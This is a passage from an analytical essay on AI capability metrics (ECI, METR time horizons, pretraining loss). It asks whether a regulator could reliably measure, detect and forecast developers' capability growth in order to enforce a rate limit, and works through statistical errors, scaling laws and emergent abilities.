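Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Training models to reason was also a real advance, and it would have produced much the same pattern. The date fits neither explanation perfectly, since Ho and colleagues place the change several months before reasoning models became common. Still, a regulator enforcing a rate limit in 2024 would have measured a near-doubling of the pace and could not have told how much of it came from the models and how much from the tests.

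### What a score is evidence of

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability before interpreting a score. Averaging the right answers assumes all questions are equally informative. An item response model assumes a hidden ability and gives more credit for harder questions. Other models assume a list of separate skills and estimate which the AI has mastered.

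To show that the choice matters, they applied four such theories to seven open models on eight tasks. Average scores and item response scores generally ranked the models the same way. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but received a lower ability score on the one with easier questions. Two skill-based theories also produced different estimates of social reasoning. One attributed some wrong answers to gaps in world knowledge, so its estimates were markedly higher.

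Jo and Wilson recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under several plausible theories. A regulator could do this by penalizing a developer only if its pace exceeded the limit on all three of ECI, time-horizon doublings and loss. That would protect developers from the quirks of any one scale, but it would miss gains that appear on only some of them, such as o3's, which barely showed up in loss. And if Lewis is right about 2024, ECI and the time horizon can be wrong at the same time.

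They also answer the view that benchmarks are just engineering tools, which need only be quick and standard. They accept this use, but argue that unstated assumptions cause trouble when people reuse the scores for another purpose. Basing a legal limit on the scores would be such a reuse.

### Uneven profiles

Even a perfectly spaced index would hide differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On an index of software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. Astra's overall lead comes partly from mathematics, where it scores 170. A cap at ECI 165 would therefore stop Astra and allow Fable, although Fable is better at software engineering, which is more directly useful than mathematics for building the next AI system.

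Defenders of a single number point out that benchmark results are strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). One number therefore summarizes much of what the benchmarks measure. But the correlations are high partly because the data include models released years apart, and a much newer model beats a much older one at almost everything. A regulator would usually compare models released within months of each other, and their rankings are more likely to differ from test to test.

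High correlations also don't solve the spacing problem. Stretching the scales doesn't change a rank correlation, so a high one supports using ECI to set a cap but not a rate limit.

The correlations between benchmark scores might also weaken under a rule that limits ECI growth. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores, and offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, though the article cites Claude's distinctive strengths as slight evidence for the contingent one. If the contingent explanation is right, a developer under the rule could focus on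 the few skills that earn the most money or speed up its research the most. The index would then rise at the permitted rate while those skills rose much faster.

Separate caps on hacking, biology and AI research would handle models that are stronger in some fields than others better than a general cap would. Each cap would still require tests that rank models correctly in its field, but nobody would have to decide how much hacking ability equals a given amount of mathematical ability.

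### A convention fixed in advance

Rules often rely on scales that have no true unit. Governments raise pensions in line with a price index, although no basket of goods represents everyone's cost of living. The index works because officials choose the basket and the method before they know the result. A regulator could do the same with ECI by fixing the benchmarks, the curve and the treatment of perfect scores in advance. Developers would then know what the rule permitted and could not dispute the scale's spacing again every time they broke the rule.

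Only this reply keeps a rate limit on general capability workable. It makes the limit enforceable, though equal steps on the scale still wouldn't represent equal gains in capability. The convention would also need frequent revision as benchmarks saturated, and developers would have a strong interest in how officials linked the new tests to the old ones.

Lewis would rather drop general capability and argue about specific questions, such as whether AI has increased cyberattacks or what customers will pay for a better model. He thinks a true scale may still be found, though he expects this to be harder for AI than it was for temperature. Early thermometers disagreed because their liquids expanded unevenly, and scientists eventually arrived at a true temperature scale by improving their theories and instruments together.

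He also accepts that people can sometimes rank gaps without measuring them. The gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. By the same reasoning, a regulator could justify calling one model a far bigger advance than another, and could make a rule against very large jumps. But that reasoning would not justify distinguishing 12 points a year from 15.

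## How precisely a growth rate can be estimated

If officials adopt such a convention and keep it for several years, a regulator then has to turn a few scores and release dates into a rate. The usual method is to plot each model's score against its release date and draw the straight line that fits best. The slope is the rate, in points per year.

### The error of a slope

If every score has the same standard error σ, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

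SE = σ ÷ √(Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the date of model i in years and t̄ is the average date. Take five models released three months apart, each with an error of 2 points. Their dates differ from the average by −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years. The squares of these add up to 0.625, whose square root is 0.79, so the standard error is 2 ÷ 0.79, or about 2.5 points a year. A developer that kept exactly to a limit of 12 points a year would get a reading anywhere between 7 and 17 about 19 times in 20.

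Waiting longer reduces the error in the estimated growth rate more than testing more models does. Testing nine models spread over one year would reduce the error only to 2.1 points a year, but spreading them over two years would reduce it to 1.0.

The table below shows slopes calculated from Epoch AI's scores, assuming each score has an independent error of 2 points. An error of this size is realistic, because Epoch AI's 90% ranges of 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 correspond to standard errors of about 1.8 and 2.0.

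| Models | Number | Period | ECI points per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters from any company, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 10 months | 16.7 | 11.4 to 21.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 months | 13.5 | 8.2 to 18.8 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | 5 | 8 months | 15.9 | 8.3 to 23.5 |

From these figures, a regulator could not show that either company had exceeded 12 points a year, or that one was progressing faster than the other. Large differences are easier to establish. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. With one year of data and an error of 2.5 points a year, a regulator could distinguish a rate of 14 from 6, but not from 12.

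### Errors that models share

The formula may be too pessimistic. The eight record-setters in the table typically lie about 1 point from their line rather than 2, partly because each had to beat the one before, which makes any series of records look smooth. But some of the error in ECI is also common to all recent models, because they take many of the same tests. If the index overrates the difficulty of one test, it gives all of them too high a score, and an equal error in every score does not change the slope.

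If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models, the standard error of the gain from one to the other is

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With an error of 2 points per model, this is 2.8 points if the errors are independent and 1.4 if their correlation is 0.75.

Time horizons show the same effect. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it usually estimates that time from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

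Errors that grow with task difficulty do not cancel out of the growth rate. One such error would arise if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had, and asked METR for the data. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, the true increase is four doublings, but it would appear to be within a limit of three a year.

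### Revised tests and different starting dates

METR revised its task set in January 2026, adding longer tasks and dropping some flawed ones. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, compared the resulting doubling-time estimates with earlier ones. The last two rows are the newsletter's own estimates.

| Models included | Earlier estimate | February 2026 estimate | Doublings per year (February) |
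|---|---|---|---|
| All | 195.8 days | 182.7 days | 2.0 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days | 122.6 days | 3.0 |
| From 2024, record-setters only | 89 days | 100 days | 3.7 |
| Last six months | – | 45.5 days | 8.0 |

For models from 2023 on, the estimate rose from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.0. Growth would have been within a limit of 2.5 by the old estimate and over it by the new one. Part of the change came from newly released models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the newsletter does not separate their effect from that of the new tasks. METR's confidence interval for the new doubling time runs from 99.6 to 149.1 days, which excludes the old estimate of 165.3 days. The published uncertainty would have been a poor guide to how far the estimate might later move.

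The choice of period matters even more. The February estimates range from two to eight doublings a year, depending on where the trend line starts. The estimate from the six-month period best reflects what developers are doing now, but it is the least reliable because it uses few models, all close together in time. A rate limit would have to specify the period in advance to prevent each side from choosing the one that suited it.

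Revisions have had a similar effect on ECI. Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025 gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, which rose to 153.3 after Epoch AI collected more results and revised its method. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, so OpenAI's measured gain over the four months between the two models grew from 2.0 points to 3.3, or from 5.9 points a year to 9.6. Under a limit of 8 points a year, these changes would have put OpenAI well over the limit even though neither model had changed.

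### Statistical criticism of METR's plot

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian examined whether the horizons themselves are sound. METR usually has about four timed human attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it has no valid human time and uses an expert's figure instead. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models use one flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for all the AI systems. The second model also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities among tasks in the same family. Nguyen and Fithian checked the models by repeatedly setting aside about a fifth of the 79 task families and using the rest to predict the results on them.

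They found that repeated attempts by the same AI system add less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. In general, n attempts with correlation ρ are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.5, six attempts are worth 1.7. A regulator who wanted a more precise reading should therefore buy more tasks before paying for more attempts at the same ones.

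For some systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals account for random variation in tasks and attempts, but they depend on METR's assumption that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time. That assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat.

They do not dispute the exponential growth. METR does not use release dates when it estimates horizons, so the steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. But the flat stretch can affect a doubling time measured from a point within it. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, and later models needed only a small gain in ability to reach 15 minutes. Ability therefore grew less in 2023 and 2024 than the number of doublings suggests.

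Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether the time a task takes humans predicts an AI system's success at it, which must be true for horizons to measure capability. They found that human time predicts success strongly over the whole set of tasks but weakly in the flat stretch. They assumed that the tasks resemble real work and that the human times are meaningful, so they did not test the objections that most critics raise.

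Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities nearly matched METR's published horizons, and came closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's plot may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures working time. That would make it useful for tracking a trend, but less suitable for a legislator who chose it because hours are easy to understand.

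### The speed-up of 2024

Detecting an acceleration is harder than estimating a rate, because it means comparing two slopes, each with its own error. If each slope has a standard error of 2.5 points a year, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5. A rise from 12 points a year to 18, measured with one year of data before the change and one year after, would be only 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

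The acceleration in 2024 was larger. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April of that year, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October. Both measures show progress speeding up, but the dates differ by six months and the size of the increase differs by a factor of about two.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the finding by comparing eight possible curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later scores, and repeated this as each new model came out. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Because frequent releases can look like faster progress, they also prepared the data in four ways, and their main conclusions held in all four.

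On ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines fitted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But a single straight line fitted best on an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in trend. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

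Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. A regulator's choice of curve could therefore determine whether a developer has broken a limit. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points in one year and 14 in the next. A straight line fitted to these scores gives a rate of 12 points a year, while a curve that bends steadily upward gives a current rate of 16. If the limit were 14 points a year, the developer would be in breach only if the regulator used the curve.

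A frontier trend can also speed up because the leader changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their pace also roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI was at the frontier after the first speed-up and Anthropic after the second. If so, each company sped up once, possibly because they began large-scale RL for reasoning at different times. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 would have triggered a limit on the whole frontier and Anthropic's would not, while a limit on each company would have applied to both in the same way.

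Anthropic's speed-up shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. METR's assessment of the company fitted a recent trend of 29 AECI points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph using only public models, only Opus models and other selections. In one reading that fits the data well, scores jumped when the larger Mythos model arrived and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation. A regulator would need to know how much of the speed-up was a jump, because a jump uses up the allowance once, while a higher growth rate breaks the limit every year. Even choosing between two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same model shifted scores by 1.6 or 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at METR's rate, or about seven weeks under a limit of 12 points a year.

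### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

In late 2026, two kinds of measure gave conflicting results for OpenAI over the same months. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's pretraining losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased November model out of the calculation.

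The figure of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the ratio between about four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio varies so much because the early slope is close to zero. If the early decline had been 0.032 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about five. A limit expressed as a multiple of past progress would have the same weakness, so a limit in units of loss per year would be better.

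Neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, shows such a break. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI gained 10.6 ECI points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2. It then gained 7.8 in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 13.5 points a year with a standard error of about 4.9. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a doubling of OpenAI's pace, but it rules out anything close to a sevenfold increase.

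A rough conversion shows the size of the conflict. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 AECI points higher. If loss always converted to points at that rate, the recent decline in loss would add about 56 points a year. One pair of models is weak evidence for that rate, but the gap is far too large for noise in ECI to explain. Either a given fall in loss now adds much less capability, or something else that had been raising scores slowed down at about the same time.

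One explanation for the fall in loss is that OpenAI used several years of improvements at once. gw (2026) treats this as the default explanation in *gw's Shortform*, noting that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. OpenAI had also struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs during those two years. Once it solved those problems, it could apply the accumulated methods and use computing power that had been available for some time. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for further, larger runs.

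On this account, the break exaggerates any change in the pace of research. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The loss therefore fell by an average of 0.057 a year, about a third of the recent rate. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely. OpenAI changed its tokenizer in 2024. That could not have caused a break in 2026, but if the change was not corrected for, it could have made earlier progress look too slow. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. Loss per token would rise by about 0.045 with no change in the model, which would hide about 0.015 of progress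 a year over the three years before the break. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio from seven to about four, which is still a large break.

Anthropic's losses are further evidence that the acceleration is not purely an artefact, since they come from a different company and different data. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November 2026 an internal model had reached 0.225, a decline of 0.043 a year since April, about twice the earlier rate. Counting only released models, the last of which came out in September, the recent decline is 0.031 a year, about one and a half times the earlier rate. Techkoll reports that METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account, because a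 company that had used its improvements as they arrived would have had a smaller backlog.

AI development may also really be speeding up, with AI systems doing more of the research. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's figures should make people more confident of this. Anthropic's faster decline is consistent with a speed-up, and a backlog at OpenAI does not rule one out. But if research had sped up sevenfold, test scores should have risen faster too. The indices are compatible with a moderate speed-up, perhaps even a doubling.

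None of this explains why the indices stayed on trend while loss fell so quickly. Techkoll describes an answer that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed on December 5. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that uses them better can score higher even if its pretraining loss has hardly changed. Models can use output tokens flexibly on ECI and MCI, so lower loss and better use of tokens both raise the scores. The balance between these two kinds of improvement has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

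This could produce a steady rise in the index. Suppose, for example, that better use of output tokens added 12 points in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, while in 2026 output tokens added 4 and pretraining added 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the contribution from pretraining had grown fivefold. The three researchers offer this as a possible explanation in a research note. METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they do not necessarily represent its view as an organization.

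Limiting how much models may write could test the hypothesis. If it is right, scores on tests that demand an immediate answer should have risen faster in early 2026, when loss also fell faster. The hypothesis is compatible with gw's account: the backlog would explain why loss fell so fast, and the shift away from gains in the use of output tokens would explain why the indices did not speed up too. Together, the two explanations fit the published figures better than a general acceleration does, though neither has yet passed a direct test.

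If a regulator had needed to act before anyone settled the question, a limit based on OpenAI's earlier decline in loss would have stopped the company in 2026, while one based on its earlier growth in ECI would probably have let it continue.

### How many months of data each measure needs

The table below shows how long it takes to detect a developer whose growth rate exceeds the target by a constant amount. It assumes one release every three months and a rule that wrongly flags a compliant developer 5% of the time. A breach counts as detectable when the chance of catching it is at least 80%, which requires a true excess of about 2.5 standard errors of the slope.

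| True excess over the target | ECI, error of 2 points | ECI, error of 1 point | Time horizon | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months | 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 9 months | 23 months | 15 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 15 months | 37 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 42 months | 27 months | 68 months | 48 months |

The ECI target is 12 points a year. The column for an error of 1 point shows the precision a regulator might achieve if half the error is common to all the models and cancels out.

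The time-horizon target is three doublings a year. Its column starts from METR's interval for the doubling time, 99.6 to 149.1 days, treated as a 95% interval. That implies a standard error of about 0.3 doublings a year after three years of data, and the other entries assume that the error shrinks in the usual way as the period gets longer. These estimates are rough and apply only to models whose horizons METR's tasks can measure. The strongest models are already near or beyond that limit, and waiting longer would not help measure them.

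For loss, the target is 0.05 a year, close to OpenAI's average since GPT-4o, and the assumed error is 0.01 per model. The error is a guess. Most of it comes from companies improving pretraining in steps, since testing two models on the same text gives a precise comparison. GPT-4.5's loss, for example, was about 0.027 below those of o1 and o3, which came out shortly before and after it. A constant excess over the target rate is therefore least realistic for this measure. A developer whose research kept to the permitted pace, but which put two years of improvements into one model, would appear to be far over the limit in any short period that included that release. Averaging over several years would protect it from a false accusation, but a developer that was really speeding up could then do so for several years before anyone could prove it.

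## Whether the next model's gain can be predicted before training

Averaging over several years doesn't help a developer that has to decide now how large a model to train. Capability rises in steps, one per model, and a step can be large. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.0 ECI points above o1-mini, released 96 days earlier, and o3 scored 4.4 points above o1 after another 120 days. A limit of 12 points a year would have permitted gains of 3.2 and 3.9 points over those intervals. A regulator could have measured either excess only after OpenAI had finished the model. To comply with a rate limit, a developer has to predict the gain before it commits to a training run, and aim low enough to allow for error in the prediction.

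If forecasts of a new model's score have a standard error of 3 points and the developer accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the limit, it must aim 4.9 points (1.645 times 3) below the permitted gain. The table shows how much gain the developer can still aim for.

| Months since the last model | Permitted gain | Gain the developer can aim for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | none |
| 6 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 7.1 |
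| 24 | 24 | 19.1 |

With a forecast error of 1 point, the same developer could aim for a gain of 1.4 points every three months. Whether a rate limit is workable therefore depends heavily on how accurate the forecasts are.

### Predicting the loss

Developers can predict pretraining loss quite well using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, training data and training compute. A developer fits the formula to small models and then uses it to estimate the loss of a large one. Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and eight colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found a power law in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

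In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.08, or 1.80. (These losses are for general text, so they are much higher than OpenAI's losses on code.)

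In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the original data from the paper's charts, refitted the same formula and got different constants. The table compares the two fits.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 2.13 |
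| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The two versions agree for a model of 10 billion parameters, close to the largest that Hoffmann and colleagues used. With ten thousand times more compute, one predicts that loss will fall by 0.33 and the other by 0.25. Small errors in fitting can therefore matter a lot over a long extrapolation.

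OpenAI nonetheless accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on private code shortly after the training run began. It used a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

A scaling law describes one combination of data, design and training method. A developer that improves this combination has to train a new set of small models and fit the formula again. Outsiders usually can't do this, so they extrapolate from past releases, and the break in OpenAI's trend shows how inaccurate that can be. Based on the slopes that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report, extending the old line in February 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.016 over the next nine months. The new line fell by about 0.117. OpenAI may well have predicted the drop from its own small experiments, but a regulator would need access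 to those experiments or would have to trust the developer's forecast.

Predictions for RL are newer and cover a much shorter range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on AI chips. A model's success rate on held-out problems followed an S-curve as RL compute grew, rising quickly and then levelling off. In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. This prediction extrapolated by a factor of two, compared with ten thousand for GPT-4's loss, and could only be made once half the run was over. The held-out problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so a regulator can't use the curve to learn what else the model can do.

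### From loss to abilities

Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But predicting test scores from loss requires knowing how the two are related, and that relationship is much weaker than the one between compute and loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law with loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely.

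Small models often score no better than chance, which makes a larger model's score hard to predict. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If every small model scores 25%, a developer has no trend to extrapolate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get around this by training a neural network to forecast scores from richer inputs than compute or loss, but it still describes reliable prediction as unsolved.

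Gains are harder to predict in real development than in controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. In practice, companies use different data and methods, and training after pretraining produces large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute.

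*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more hopeful. It claims that pretrained models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities in advance. The first developer to reach a given perplexity would not know what capabilities to expect, but a second developer could learn from the first one's results. This could help a regulator predict what companies behind the frontier will build, though predicting what will be built at the frontier is more urgent. The claim also applies only before RL, which put o1 far ahead of GPT-4o at the same perplexity.

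Release date can stand in for some of that later training. Ivanov's formula for open models uses loss and release date, and it fits ECI scores closely. But he fitted it to scores already known, and he found that the result could change more when he used only one company's models.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Abilities that small models lack altogether are the hardest to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models could do almost no multi-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

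In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change. For example, if a sum is marked wrong whenever any digit is wrong, a model that improves from one correct digit out of four to three still scores zero. When Schaeffer et al. gave partial credit, GPT-3's sudden improvement became gradual.

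*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. Let a model's hidden score be

z = a × log(s) + b

where s is the size of the model. Suppose a test reports 1 if z is above some threshold and 0 if it isn't. The hidden score rises smoothly, but the reported score jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular size.

The same thing happens when a task has many steps. Suppose breaking into a computer system takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰.

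| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Success on each step rises by about ten points from row to row, but success on the whole task rises by about 11 points over the first three increases and by 80 over the last two. A tester who scored only the whole task would see the weakest model succeed about once per thousand attempts, and could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

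The jump is still real for a regulator. A break-in that fails at the ninth step steals no data, so what matters is success on the whole task, which goes from rare to routine within two models. Schaeffer and his co-authors give the regulator a way to predict the jump, by measuring success at each step and calculating success on the whole task from that.

That method magnifies small errors. If a developer forecasts 90% success per step and is off by up to 3 points in either direction, the chance of completing the task could be between 25% and 48%. The tester must also know in advance which steps the task requires. Models can also learn to recover from mistakes. A model that notices and repairs half of its failed steps goes from 90% to 95% per step and from 35% to 60% on the whole task, even if its first attempts at each step are no better than before.

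OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-4. It used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict the average logarithm of the success rate on a set of programming problems, and the prediction was close. However, it left out the 15 hardest problems, where new abilities are most likely to show up and small models provide the least evidence.

Later studies found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested copies of models saved during training on two multiple-choice exams. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous scores, the probability a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved abruptly. This is good evidence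 that continuous scoring is not enough to remove the jumps, but it doesn't show that the model changed abruptly inside. The probability of the right option also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong ones, and average loss on ordinary text reveals little about that.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous statistics, including the length and variety of the words a small model produced, changed abruptly at the same time. Schaeffer and his co-authors had accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

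Their test for jumps may also miss some. It divides a model family's total improvement by its median improvement from one size to the next, and counts a jump only if the ratio is high. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the ratio of 8.5 falls below the threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

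*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. This dispute matters less for a limit on general capability than for a cap on one ability, because an index averages many tasks that models learn at different times. A developer could therefore forecast a model's ECI score reasonably well but be quite wrong about whether the model can carry out a ten-step attack.

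### How forecasts have turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting the best model's benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from pretraining compute or release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability from compute or date, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single factor that best explains results across many benchmarks.

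The test covered six benchmarks and 38 models, sorted by date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the earliest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points of benchmark score.

| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
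|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

In the middle of a benchmark's range, where scores rise fastest, an error of 8 to 10 percentage points corresponds to a little under 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 4 to 5 on WeirdML. The 3-point error assumed at the start of this section is therefore realistic. But some of the periods tested were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made a year ahead would be.

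The two best forecasting methods start from the release date. This makes them less useful to a regulator, who can't infer the size of a planned training run from a date. Release date works as a predictor because compute and training methods have both improved steadily over time. A rate limit is meant to change that pattern, and if it did, forecasts based on the old pattern would stop working.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks that test agents: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, which consists of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and where a score of 1 is expert level. The first two rows of the table assume the best publicly known tools and prompts.

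| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% (RE-Bench: a score of 1) | 95% range for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (simple tools) | 0.73 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports that its forecasts did not account for models that spend more computing time on each answer, and that some of the researchers thought the forecasts were too conservative. But on SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was about seven points too high, or three to four months early. The best score had reached nearly 80% by late November 2025, as *The November Revolution* recounts, and was still at about that level in January.

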